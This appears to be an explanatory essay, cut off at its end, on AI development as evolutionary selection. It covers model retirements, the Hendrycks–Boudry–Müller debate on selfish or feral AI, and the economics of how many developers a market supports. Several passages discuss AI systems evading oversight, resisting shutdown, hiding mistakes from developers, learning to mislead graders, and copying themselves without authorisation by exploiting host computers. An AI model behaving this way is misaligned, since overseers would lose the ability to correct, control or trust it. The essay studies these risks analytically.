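# Competition among AI developers as a selection process, and the AI population it may produce

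## What it means for AI systems to be selected, and how a population of them is counted

Companies that develop artificial intelligence compete for users, money and computing power. As they compete, they copy, sell and build on some AI models and withdraw others. In biology, selection is a process in which variants with different traits pass on those traits and, because of them, leave different numbers of copies or descendants. Several researchers have asked whether competition among AI developers is a process of this kind, which traits it would favour if so, and whether it leads towards many different AI systems or a few dominant ones.

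What it means for AI systems to be selected, and how to count them, depends a good deal on which things one treats as competing. A company can prosper while its best-known product disappears, and other products can take over everything people liked about the lost product.

### The replacement of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was for a time the standard model in ChatGPT. In August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5. Some users had grown attached to the old model's people-pleasing manner and protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The company removed it from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that most usage had moved to a newer model, GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. But only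 paying subscribers could select an old model, and everybody started on a newer one by default, so the figure counts the people who went out of their way to keep GPT-4o rather than everyone who would have preferred it.

Google's release of its Gemini 3 models in November 2025 led OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to issue an internal "code red" to speed up the release of GPT-5.2, according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users*.

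What competition selected here depends on whether we count firms, models, or ways of using a model. OpenAI lost nothing, since it owned both the old model and the new one. GPT-4o lost its place in ChatGPT but remained available through OpenAI's API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call a model. GPT-4o's manner fared better than the model itself. OpenAI said that users' comments on the model's warmth and its help with creative work had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a friendlier tone. The custom chatbots that customers had built on GPT-4o, each a model plus the customer's own instructions, also survived. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, they moved automatically to the closest equivalent among the newer models.

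Replacement has since become routine, and popularity offers little protection against it. GPT-5.6 came out in July 2026 to what Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) described as rave reviews. By late November, OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 and was aiming to retire the flagship version of GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a running copy of the company's announcements. Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that fans of the old model called the new one inferior. Users' affection is one influence on whether a model stays in service, but the developer decides, and it must also consider the cost of running an old model alongside a new one.

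### Models, copies and agents

A developer here is an organisation that trains AI models. A frontier developer is one whose best model is at or near the highest measured capability at the time. A model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the (often billions of) numbers that training adjusts until the program gives good outputs. The weights are stored in a file, so a computer can copy them exactly. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on far fewer examples, to suit it to some purpose, which turns the old weights into a new set. A lineage is a model and all the models that people derive from it by further training, merging or compression.

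A computer runs a model by loading its weights and applying them to a task. A running copy is one such instance, with its own instructions and context. It usually has a system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator writes and the user seldom sees. An agent is a running copy that has access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and takes many steps on its own towards a goal.

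People can use a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, only through the service of its developer or a partner. They can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it. OpenAI also released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025 for teams that wanted to run and customise models themselves. Once other people have downloaded a model, its developer has no practical way to retire it.

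Product names are a poor guide to how many models there are. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, o3-pro uses the same underlying model as o3 but thinks for longer, so the two names refer to one model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), by contrast, introduced three models under the number GPT-5.6: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper one for everyday work; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest.

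### Lewontin's three conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, none of which mentions genes. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation). Variants differ in their rates of survival and reproduction, depending on the environment (differential reproduction). Parents that contribute many descendants to later generations tend to have offspring that do the same (heredity). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, called this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea, but proposed two new versions because such a summary can serve either of two purposes.

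If any one of the three conditions is missing, the process stops. If all models were identical, copying one more than another would change nothing. If they differed but were equally successful, the mix would shift only by luck. Heredity is the easiest condition to overlook. Suppose a model spreads because its owner also makes phones and installs it on every one. The model differs from its rivals and multiplies faster. But if other companies fine-tune it and sell the results without phones, those descendants may do no better than other models, in which case the original model's success was not heritable.

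Lewontin's wording also leaves open what counts as an individual. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, selection for swiftness in deer acts on the single animal, because swiftness belongs to the whole deer and not to its cells or its herd. Other cases are less clear, and philosophers of biology have distinguished several roles that different things may fill. Richard Dawkins distinguished the replicator, which gets copied, from the vehicle that carries it. David Hull added the lineage, which is usually what evolves as a result. These roles map fairly easily onto AI. The weights are a natural candidate for the replicator. The running copy, which customers use and judge, corresponds to the vehicle, and the lineage changes over the years.

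### What plays the part of reproduction and of death

The first level of selection is the firm. Economists have treated markets as evolutionary since at least the 1980s, when Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter made the case at length. An AI company has no offspring in the ordinary sense. The closest equivalents are growth and imitation, as when rivals adopt its methods or its former staff found new companies. Bankruptcy and takeover are the equivalents of death, and giving up on frontier models is a milder one. The comparison is awkward because a firm, unlike an animal born slow, can change the traits it competes on during the contest. In the week that GPT-5.6 came out, Axios noted, Meta and SpaceXAI both released updated models in an effort to catch up.

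The analogy is closer for model lineages. Deriving a new model, for example by fine-tuning, corresponds to reproduction, and retiring a model corresponds to death. Unlike death, retirement can be reversed, as it was once for GPT-4o. *Where do old AI models go when they die?* (Caswell, 2026) reports that companies rarely delete retired models; some models vanish from the app but keep running behind the scenes, and at least one company keeps its old ones in storage. Customers who fine-tune a closed model, unlike those who fine-tune an open-weight one, risk losing their version when the developer shuts it off. A blog post, *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (Digital Matters, 2026), listed seventeen model identifiers that OpenAI was due to shut off on that date, including the original GPT-4o, along with versions that customers had fine-tuned.

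Heredity is hard to trace at this level because a developer can reuse a training recipe without reusing the weights. OpenAI presented GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as the first to combine the "training stacks" (roughly, the methods and software) of two earlier lines. Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, can carry abilities from one company's model into another's. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026) describes present-day large language models as a case of "persistence without descent". Developers retrain and update them, and improvements carry over into the next version, but the systems do not reproduce independently. Rainey compares this to Lamarckian inheritance, in which organisms pass on traits they acquired during life, and contrasts it with AI systems that would copy themselves and vary. Researchers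 disagree about whether AI development today fully meets Lewontin's conditions.

Prompts and agent configurations can undergo selection while the underlying model stays the same. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to work this way. Twenty agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 but each with its own system prompt, answered arithmetic problems for an invented currency. Agents lost money for wrong answers in one market and for every token of output (a word or part of one) in another. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the experimenters removed it as bankrupt. To replace it, they picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude write a variation on its prompt. Bankruptcy served as death and rewriting as reproduction, and the prompt was the only thing that differed between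 agents or passed from parent to offspring. The agents never learned the payment rule or how well they were doing.

The process is looser outside the laboratory. In January 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational default personality through what it labelled a system prompt update. This changed the system's character for users without requiring a new model.

At the last level, selection happens during training. In reinforcement learning, a common method, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make whatever the high-scoring attempts had in common more likely. A behaviour "reproduces" when it becomes more likely and dies when its probability falls to almost zero. This process doesn't involve copying files or selling to customers, though customers' preferences can influence the scores.

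A behaviour can outlast the model in which people first noticed it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model overly agreeable, or sycophantic. In October 2026, several generations later, the company was adjusting GPT-6 to reduce flattering language, according to Releasebot. GPT-6 may have inherited the habit through data and methods that OpenAI reused, which would be heredity between models. Alternatively, training may have produced it afresh because people tend to reward flattery. Outsiders cannot tell from the release notes which of these happened.

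### Four ways to count the population

An AI population can be counted in at least four ways: by developers, model lineages, running copies, or distinct behaviours. These counts can move in opposite directions. Suppose three developers each train a model from scratch and run 10,000 copies of it. A few years later, all three instead fine-tune the same open-weight model and run a million copies between them. The number of lineages has fallen from three to one, while the number of copies has risen from 30,000 to a million. A tester could count distinct behaviours by giving every system the same thousand hard questions and grouping those that fail the same ones.

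| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 3 | 3 |
| Model lineages | 3 | 1 |
| Running copies | 30,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Distinct behaviours (groups with the same failures) | 3 | 1 |

Someone who follows company news would see no change. Someone who counts copies would see a population explosion, and the tester would see a monoculture, in which many systems behave alike or fail on the same cases, whoever makes them. The last row is the hardest to establish because it depends on the test. If customers write 500 different system prompts, a tester who looks at tone and subject matter might find 500 behaviours in the later population, even though the systems could all get the same questions wrong.

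Such a divergence occurred on a small scale in the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues. There were always twenty running copies of one model from one developer, but the number of prompt families descended from the twenty founders fell. After 25 rounds of the market that charged for tokens, an average of 1.3 families survived, and in eight of ten runs the whole population descended from a single founder. An average of 5.1 families survived in the market that punished wrong answers, and only 6.7 survived in a control without payments. In the control, the experimenters removed two agents at random each round and copied the prompts of randomly chosen others.

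So chance alone eliminated about two thirds of the lineages, and a fall in their number is weak evidence of selection unless we know how many would have died out anyway. The gap between 6.7 and 1.3 is stronger evidence, because the token market removed agents at almost exactly the same rate as the control. Part of that gap must come from the rule that only the five most profitable agents could become parents, which reduces the number of surviving lineages regardless of why those five are profitable.

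A plain count also gives a developer with a thousand users the same weight as one with a billion. The effective number corrects for this. It is one divided by the sum of the competitors' squared shares, a sum economists call the Herfindahl index. The result is the number of equal-sized competitors that would produce the same concentration. If three developers hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a market, the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. They add up to 0.38, so the effective number is 1/0.38, or about 2.6, compared with exactly 3 for three equal developers. If one developer has 90 per cent and ten others have 1 per cent each, the effective number is about 1.2, although the plain count is eleven.

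The sum of squares is the chance that two customers picked at random use the same developer or, when the shares are of running copies, that two copies picked at random come from the same developer. This makes the measure easy to apply to any of the four populations, as long as one states which. If the million copies in the invented example are split 50, 30 and 20 percent among their makers, the effective number of developers is 2.6 and the effective number of lineages is 1. However, the measure does not account for similarity between models. Three separately trained models of equal size would count as three even if they gave identical answers to every question.

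The terms used to describe where the competition might end concern power more than numbers. An oligopoly is a market with a few sellers, each large enough that its decisions affect the others. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This goes well beyond a monopoly, since a company with no rivals still has to obey a government. In a multipolar outcome, several independent AI systems, or their owners, hold comparable power. None of these outcomes determines how many lineages or copies exist. A singleton could run a billion copies of fifty unrelated models. If the three developers in the example answered to three rival governments of similar strength, the world would be multipolar even though all three used descendants of one model.

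## Evolutionary theory: whether competition among developers is natural selection

In 2023, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, made the best-known argument that competition among developers amounts to natural selection. Hendrycks concluded that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. Much of what biologists and philosophers have since written on the subject answers or defends this argument.

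### Hendrycks's argument

Competition among companies and among armed forces can shift control to AI systems without anyone wanting it to. Each organisation gains an advantage over its rivals by handing work to AI systems once the systems do it more cheaply than people. At first, people check the results. After a year without a serious mistake, the checking looks like a waste of money, and an organisation that still pays for it falls behind one that has stopped.

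The next premise is that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. They vary, because customers adapt them to different jobs and give them different rules. Some designs spread further than others. New systems also resemble old ones, even when a developer trains a model from scratch, since the developer reuses whatever methods and data worked last time. Hendrycks therefore doesn't require literal copying. The mathematical backing is the Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

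change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of descendants a system leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more descendants. The last term is the average change in the trait from parent to descendant, weighted by the number of descendants each parent leaves. It would include the effect of a developer retraining every new version to have less of the trait. The equation does not refer to genes or living things.

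The premise that critics dispute most is that selection tends to favour selfishness. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has all the first one's options and a few more, so it will usually earn more. Similarly, an agent that is disruptive to switch off because a company relies on it every day is more likely to be running next year than one the company can easily do without. Animals mostly help their relatives, or partners who can return the favour. People are not related to AI systems, and Hendrycks expects people to have little to offer systems that outdo them at everything.

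If all this is right, careful developers cannot solve the problem on their own. Some may build AI that puts human interests first, but others will build less scrupulous AI that outcompetes it.

Hendrycks calls any behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system at others' expense, with or without intent, so an AI that takes over a clerk's job may count. Markets will plausibly favour selfishness in this broad sense. But the systems that would threaten human control are those that seize resources or resist their owners, and a further argument is needed to show that markets will favour them too.

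The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, complained that Hendrycks had offered a string of verbal arguments where a formal model, of the kind common in evolutionary biology and economics, would have been more useful. Cowen wanted a model with two simple assumptions. The first was that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. The second was that people can use principal-agent contracts, which economists study as a way to get good work from someone with different interests. Risk-averse AIs might shirk somewhat under such a contract, but if they shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them.

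The contracts are the weaker suggestion, because they assume an AI that wants to be paid, and whether AIs will have interests of their own is part of the dispute. The assumption about pleasing people is central. In terms of the Price equation, it means that the covariance between selfishness and number of descendants is negative, at least while people do the choosing and can tell what they are choosing. Cowen allowed that some buyers may want a ruthless agent, but he doubted that most would, just as most employers don't look for ruthless staff.

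### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. His argument that selection applies to AI relies on a broad sense, based on those conditions, that also covers a farmer deciding which cows to breed. But the observation that selection makes creatures selfish comes from wild nature, where nobody directs the breeding, so he needs a narrower sense to conclude that selection will make AI selfish.

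Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. Selection under domestication can be as harsh as in the wild and still produce the opposite of selfishness. Breeders of many kinds of dog killed the aggressive animals or kept them from breeding, and ended up with meek and obedient ones. Boudry and Friederich think that AI systems are domesticated in this sense. People decided to build and release GPT-5. It did not emerge from GPT-4 making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

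Boudry and Friederich point out that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. Some breeders deliberately produced fighting dogs, and an army could breed lethal AI systems while controlling every copy.

Fierce competition may also prevent a company from breeding AI for docility, as Hendrycks argued. Boudry and Friederich respond with the history of aviation and nuclear power. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, regulators set standards and a disaster can ruin a company. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing, for example, revealed serious security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI will be harder to regulate than either because it has so many uses and engineers understand so little of how a trained model works. They add, however,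 that breeders succeeded for millennia without knowing about genes.

The airline comparison is also limited because passengers bear the risk themselves and hear about crashes. Someone who hires an agent that is willing to mislead people may profit while strangers are harmed, and in that case the customer's choice rewards willingness to mislead.

Darwin recognised a case in between, which he called unconscious selection, where people favour certain animals and so change the breed without meaning to. Boudry and Friederich mention this case, and it seems the closest to the AI market. Some users protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. A developer that wants to keep such users has a reason to build warmth, and perhaps some flattery, into its next model, even though the users were not trying to produce flattering machines. Human choice can therefore produce traits that nobody asked for. Whether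 selfishness could be one of them depends on whether it makes a product more attractive.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point. If AI systems started to copy themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do, and competed for computing time and money over many generations, selection could well make them selfish and hard to get rid of. This is called "going feral", a term biologists use for domestic animals that have escaped and breed on their own. Boudry and Friederich suggest that even then the process might not be blind, because a very intelligent system could plan its own successors, as developers do now.

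### What developers select

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, argues in AI Prospects' *The Resource Frame* that machine-learning development selects parameters (the weights), architectures and training procedures for how well they perform a task. It doesn't select whole systems for whether they survive. An animal that fails to keep itself alive leaves no offspring, so selection for survival has shaped everything about animals. An AI model can sit unused on a disk for a year without losing anything.

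AI development also uses information in ways that natural selection cannot. A failed organism affects later generations only by being absent from their ancestry. In gradient descent, the usual method of training, an algorithm makes many small adjustments to a model's weights, and it can use even a useless intermediate state to help find which adjustments would be better. When one team finds a better architecture, other teams can adopt it at once, whereas bats cannot acquire the wings of birds.

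Selection may also have no lasting individual to act on. Drexler notes that developers increasingly assemble products from several models, sometimes dozens, which start up for a task and stop when it is done. Drexler again compares AI to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing, and expects the danger to be that AI will become too good at pleasing people, as social media did when companies optimised it for engagement. Models can also imitate the ambition and fear of death common in the human writing they were trained on, but Drexler regards these as learned patterns, which developers can modify more easily than basic drives.

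This is a good account of training, but it is less convincing about what happens afterwards, since companies keep some whole models in service and retire others. GPT-4o came back for several months because people were fond of it, so a trait of the model did prolong its use. The absence of survival from the training objective does not settle much, because survival was not an objective in biology either, where the animals that happened to survive left the descendants. Drexler does show that the link between a model's traits and its future is loose. OpenAI still retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it built the model's successors by choosing methods and data, which did not require the old model to act to preserve itself.

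### The exchange in PNAS

The debate reached *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, on 20 April 2026 with the publication of *Evolvable AI*. The paper is by Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses; Luc Steels, an AI researcher; and Eörs Szathmáry, a biologist known for work on the major transitions in evolution, such as the step from single cells to many-celled bodies. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution, and warn that it may soon emerge.

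They distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment that nobody controls. The distinction resembles the one between domestication and going feral, but they are much less reassured by it. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they argue that a system need not be intelligent to be dangerous, since the simple rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects. They also expect AI to evolve faster than living things, because it can pass on what it has learned and improve itself by design.

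Boudry replied in a long essay and then in a shorter commentary, which *PNAS* published in July under the title "Domesticated, not feral". The essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, takes its opponents' examples one at a time. An early example is Tierra, a digital environment in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. It produced parasites, and then parasites of the parasites. Boudry accepts it as real Darwinian evolution, safely confined to a sandbox. A recent example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues think this is edging towards an ecosystem. Boudry argues that it is breeding, because people chose the tests, which are sets of programming problems, and performance on them largely decides which agents have offspring.

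They disagree more deeply about who the breeders are. Müller and colleagues had objected that the domestication argument assumes central control. With open-weight models, hobbyists, customers and rival companies all influence which versions spread. A developer may select for docility, but a platform may then select for whatever keeps people scrolling, or a criminal for skill at breaking into computers. Boudry replies that breeding doesn't require central control, since nobody ran a central programme for medieval crops or dogs. Boudry also argues that if a criminal breeds a harmful AI, the harm comes from human intentions, as it does when a tobacco company makes cigarettes more addictive.

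This description seems right, but it removes some of the reassurance that made domestication attractive. Boudry and Friederich argued that foresighted people would weed out dangerous traits. But if some breeders want those traits, they can use foresight to select for them. This leaves only the narrower claim that such an AI would serve its breeder's purposes and would not develop its own will to survive.

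In *Reply to Boudry*, published on 2 July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) begin with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They then argue that even breeding can go wrong, because the evaluation of complex systems will inevitably be "phenotypic". Testers can observe what a system does but cannot determine its future behaviour from its weights, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures.

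A tester who runs 10,000 trials and sees no failure can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a million copies that each did the task once could still produce about 300 failures. More tests lower the bound but never bring it to zero, and the tests must also resemble the situations in which the system will work.

The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or did so without authorisation by exploiting flaws in the computers that hosted them. Müller and colleagues say that this copying did not result from evolution but makes an ecosystem scenario possible. The experiments are their most concrete evidence. A reader of Boudry and Friederich might have counted on AI systems being unable to reproduce by themselves, and the experiments remove that obstacle. Several other obstacles remain.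 An escaped copy needs computing power that it can use without being noticed or shut down, and its descendants have to differ in ways that they pass on.

Boudry returned to the argument in *What Does AI Want?*, after the reply came out. He argues that precaution has a poor record because it ignores the harm of doing without a technology. During the pandemic, Denmark invoked precaution to suspend the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although COVID caused far more of them. He also says that breeders relied on phenotypic evaluation alone until modern genetics.

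Boudry also denies that language models really deceive anyone. A moth with misleading wing patterns deceives in a biological sense because the trick's success affects how many copies of its genes there will be. In Boudry's view, a deployed model's future does not depend on how well it fools people. That may be true of a single running copy, but it overlooks reinforcement learning, in which a habit of misleading can spread because it fooled the grader. This feedback loop exists even though developers can correct the habit once they notice it. Boudry expects them to do so, since laboratories retrain models that behave badly.

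Both sides want to ban the release of self-replicating agents, but they disagree about how near the danger is. In a second letter to the journal, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) observe that nobody has said how to measure when a breeder scenario turns into an ecosystem, which may be why the disagreement has been so hard to settle. They propose that evaluators ask of any AI deployment, "Can this system become a lineage?" The answer would depend on whether the system can start new instances of itself, whether prompts, memories or tools persist from one instance to the next, whether anything varies them, what pressures select among them, and what access the system has to the outside world. The simulated market of arithmetic agents, for example, had heredity, variation and selection, but the experimenters did all the copying and the agents could not leave.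 Rana and Singh also propose that developers keep lineage records.

### Selection for intelligence

The comparison with domestic animals may not hold for the traits being selected. Müller and colleagues argue that breeders selected for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect whether people can control the animal. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people can control animals because people have greater cognitive ability.

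This is not quite right about animals. Many breeders selected for obedience, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research itself says that thousands of years of breeding made domestic species more controllable. But no breeder ever raised an animal's intelligence towards the human level, let alone past it, so the history of dogs offers little guidance about AI.

Boudry answers with the example of chess programs, which programmers have been making stronger for decades. The programs now play far better than any grandmaster, but they are no harder to control. Boudry argues that ability does not bring a wish to dominate. Somebody has to program that wish, or thousands of generations of blind selection have to produce it.

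The distinction between ability and inclination is sound, but chess is a poor test. A chess program's skills are useless for anything but chess. The agents that companies now want can write software, find security flaws and work unattended for long periods, and an AI would need the same skills to copy itself without permission. So selection for useful work raises the ability to escape, even if it leaves the inclination unchanged.

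How much selection could then strengthen this inclination depends on how well people detect it. In an example with invented numbers, a few AI systems hide their mistakes, and customers therefore copy them 25 per cent more often than honest systems. In every generation, developers catch and withdraw a fraction d of the dishonest systems, so the ratio of dishonest to honest systems is multiplied by 1.25 × (1 − d). If developers catch more than a fifth of them, the trait dies out. If they catch only a tenth, the ratio grows by 12.5 per cent a generation, and a trait that began in one system in a thousand reaches half the population after 59 generations. That takes almost 15 years if a new generation appears every three months, but two and a half days if agents rewrite one another's instructions every hour.

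Domestication can therefore work even if people miss most of the bad cases, provided they catch enough to cancel the advantage. This counts against Müller and colleagues' demand that control over reproduction be absolute. They are right that imperfect control favours whatever evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria, but vaccination wiped out smallpox without reaching everybody. Boudry thinks feral AI will probably appear at some point and expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs hunting the feral ones.

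As AI systems become more intelligent, they may gain more from hiding their mistakes and be harder to catch. Greater intelligence may also improve detection if developers use capable models for inspection. Evolutionary theory doesn't determine which effect is larger, so the argument from cognitive ability is a reason to doubt the domestication analogy but doesn't establish that control will fail.

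### What the theories imply for the make-up of the population

A prediction about AI systems' traits does not specify how many systems there will be or how closely related they will be. Whether the AIs are selfish or docile, they could belong to one lineage or thousands.

Hendrycks expects many AI systems to multiply and improve gradually, with no single one leaping ahead of the rest overnight. He also expects customers to want specialised agents. But he thinks companies with weaker designs will copy stronger ones, and that selection will push the survivors towards the same selfish habits. There would then be more running copies but fewer distinct behaviours, at least in the respects that matter for safety.

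Boudry also considers many developers and customers, but draws the opposite conclusion about behaviour. Breeders with different tastes produced many breeds of dog, so Boudry argues that different buyers should make AI less likely to converge on a single type. The inference is reasonable, but all dog breeds descend from wolves. The AI equivalent would be thousands of specialised versions of a few base models, which might differ in manner but still share any weaknesses of the base models.

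Lineages may become difficult to count because, as Boudry and Friederich note, developers borrow so freely from one another that the lineages merge, especially where companies publish their models. Bacteria do something similar when they pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, an account of the April paper, describes how a language model might go further by predicting which abilities it needed to survive and then finding code that supplied them. Borrowing among developers lets many of them stay in business while their models become more alike.

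An ecosystem scenario might preserve more variety than a market does. Tierra showed frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. A parasite does well while hosts are plentiful and badly once it has used them up, so neither takes over permanently. Buyers of AI, by contrast, may all want the same best model. Müller and colleagues recommend central human control over which systems reproduce as a safeguard, but this would reduce variety further if it left only a few organisations with permission to build and copy advanced AI.

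Drexler argues that the number of agents hardly matters, because a product may consist of many short-lived copies with no lasting identity. Copies that pool what they learn and receive the same update would belong to one lineage and mostly behave alike, however many there were.

Selection explains which variants increase relative to others, but not how many can coexist. In nature, that number depends largely on how many different ways organisms can get the resources they need. The nearest equivalent for AI developers is the number of customers who want something different from everyone else, weighed against the cost of building a model for them.

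## Economic theory: how many developers a market can support

Ecologists use a simple equation to describe how competing types become more or less common. It shows why one type often eliminates the others and what allows several to survive. AI developers must also pay the full cost of developing a model before they can serve their first customer, and only a limited number can recover that cost from the same market.

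### Growth, exclusion and niches

The replicator equation describes a population of several types, each of which makes faithful copies of itself. A type's fitness is the average number of copies that each member leaves in the next round. If the type has share x and fitness f, and f̄ is the average fitness of the whole population, then in each round

change in x = x (f − f̄) / f̄

A type's share grows in proportion to its fitness minus the average fitness. The Price equation reduces to this when the trait is membership of a type and offspring always belong to their parent's type. For AI, a round could be a month, and a model's fitness could be the number of customers it has next month for each one it has now.

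Suppose two models start with half the customers each, and one has a fitness of 1.1 while the other has 1.0. The average fitness is 1.05, so the better model's share rises from 50 to about 52.4 per cent in the first round. The ratio of its customers to its rival's grows by 10 per cent every round. After about 23 rounds the ratio is nine to one, or 90 per cent of customers, and after 48 it is about 97 to one. A smaller advantage has the same result but takes longer. If the advantage were 1 per cent, the better model would need about 221 rounds to reach 90 per cent.

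Two types that live on exactly the same resource cannot coexist forever, because one will be at least slightly better at using it. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. In the 1930s the biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of Paramecium, a single-celled organism, on the same food, and one drove the other to extinction. But the losing species survived alongside a third, which fed in a different part of the tube.

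Suppose that a model becomes less attractive as it becomes more common. Its fitness is 1.2 minus 0.4 times its share, against a rival's constant 1.0. Its fitness is 1.16 with a tenth of the customers, so its share grows, and 0.84 with nine tenths, so its share shrinks. The two are equally fit when each has half the customers, and they settle there whatever shares they started with. Each does relatively better when it is rare, which is what happens when each has a niche, a resource that the other uses less well. But a type that is too far behind won't survive even with a niche. If the first model's fitness were 1.5 minus 0.4 times its share, it would still be 1.1 when the model had every customer, and the rival would die out.

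Something like this crowding happened to Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion, but the company had to buy extra computing power under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones. Its adjusted operating margin fell from 19 to 15 per cent, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). A developer that outgrows its data centres must charge more, ration its customers or earn less on each of them, each of which leaves room for a rival. That room lasts only until the new data centres are ready. A rival has a more durable niche if it serves a group of customers who want something different.

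### What fixed costs add

A developer with 1 per cent of the customers has to train an entire model to serve them, whereas in the replicator equation a type with 1 per cent of the population can persist indefinitely if its fitness is average.

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide a developer's costs into three. Pre-training produces a general model from vast amounts of data. Fine-tuning adapts the model to a particular area of use, which costs far less but must be repeated for each area. Both costs are fixed, meaning they don't depend on how many people use the model. The third cost, the computing that each use requires, is low. When they wrote, OpenAI charged $1 for about 100,000 tokens of GPT-4o's output, while the computing to train Google's Gemini Ultra had cost an estimated $130 million.

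This cost structure creates economies of scale, because every additional customer lowers the average cost. Developers also benefit from economies of scope. One model can correct prose, plan a holiday and look for errors in a program, so a developer can enter a new line of business without paying for pre-training again.

A rough calculation shows how fixed costs limit the number of firms. Suppose an industry's gross profit, the amount customers pay beyond what it costs to serve them, is $60 billion a year, and the firms share it equally. If each firm must spend $10 billion a year on research and training to stay in the market, six firms can break even. A seventh would reduce each firm's share to $8.6 billion. If staying in costs $30 billion, there is room for only two firms, but if gross profit also triples, to $180 billion, there is room for six again. Rising research and training costs therefore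 reduce the number of developers a market can support only if they grow faster than gross profit.

It makes sense to treat these as yearly costs, because models age quickly. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came from models six months old or less (Azhar 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*). An AI developer has to replace its models about twice a year, whereas a railway company can collect fares on the same track for decades.

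The calculation is too simple in one respect, because the industry's gross profit depends on how many firms compete. In the textbook model of Cournot competition, firms decide how much to supply and the price adjusts. If customers spend a fixed total S, each of n identical firms earns a gross profit of S/n². With spending of $360 billion, six firms earn $10 billion each, as before. If the fixed cost rises to $30 billion, three firms survive rather than two, because prices rise as competitors leave and each of the three earns $40 billion. Adding firms is also harder under this formula, because for a given fixed cost, spending must quadruple before the number of firms can double.

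Bertrand competition is harsher. The products are identical and every customer buys the cheapest, so rivals undercut one another until the price equals the cost of serving one more customer, which leaves nothing to cover fixed costs. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib illustrate this in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) with a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. If a second firm built another, competition would force both to sell at running cost, and neither would recover the cost of building its factory.

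Fierce price competition can be a reason to expect fewer firms in the long run, though people often cite falling AI prices as a sign that the market will continue to support many developers.

### Price wars and concentration

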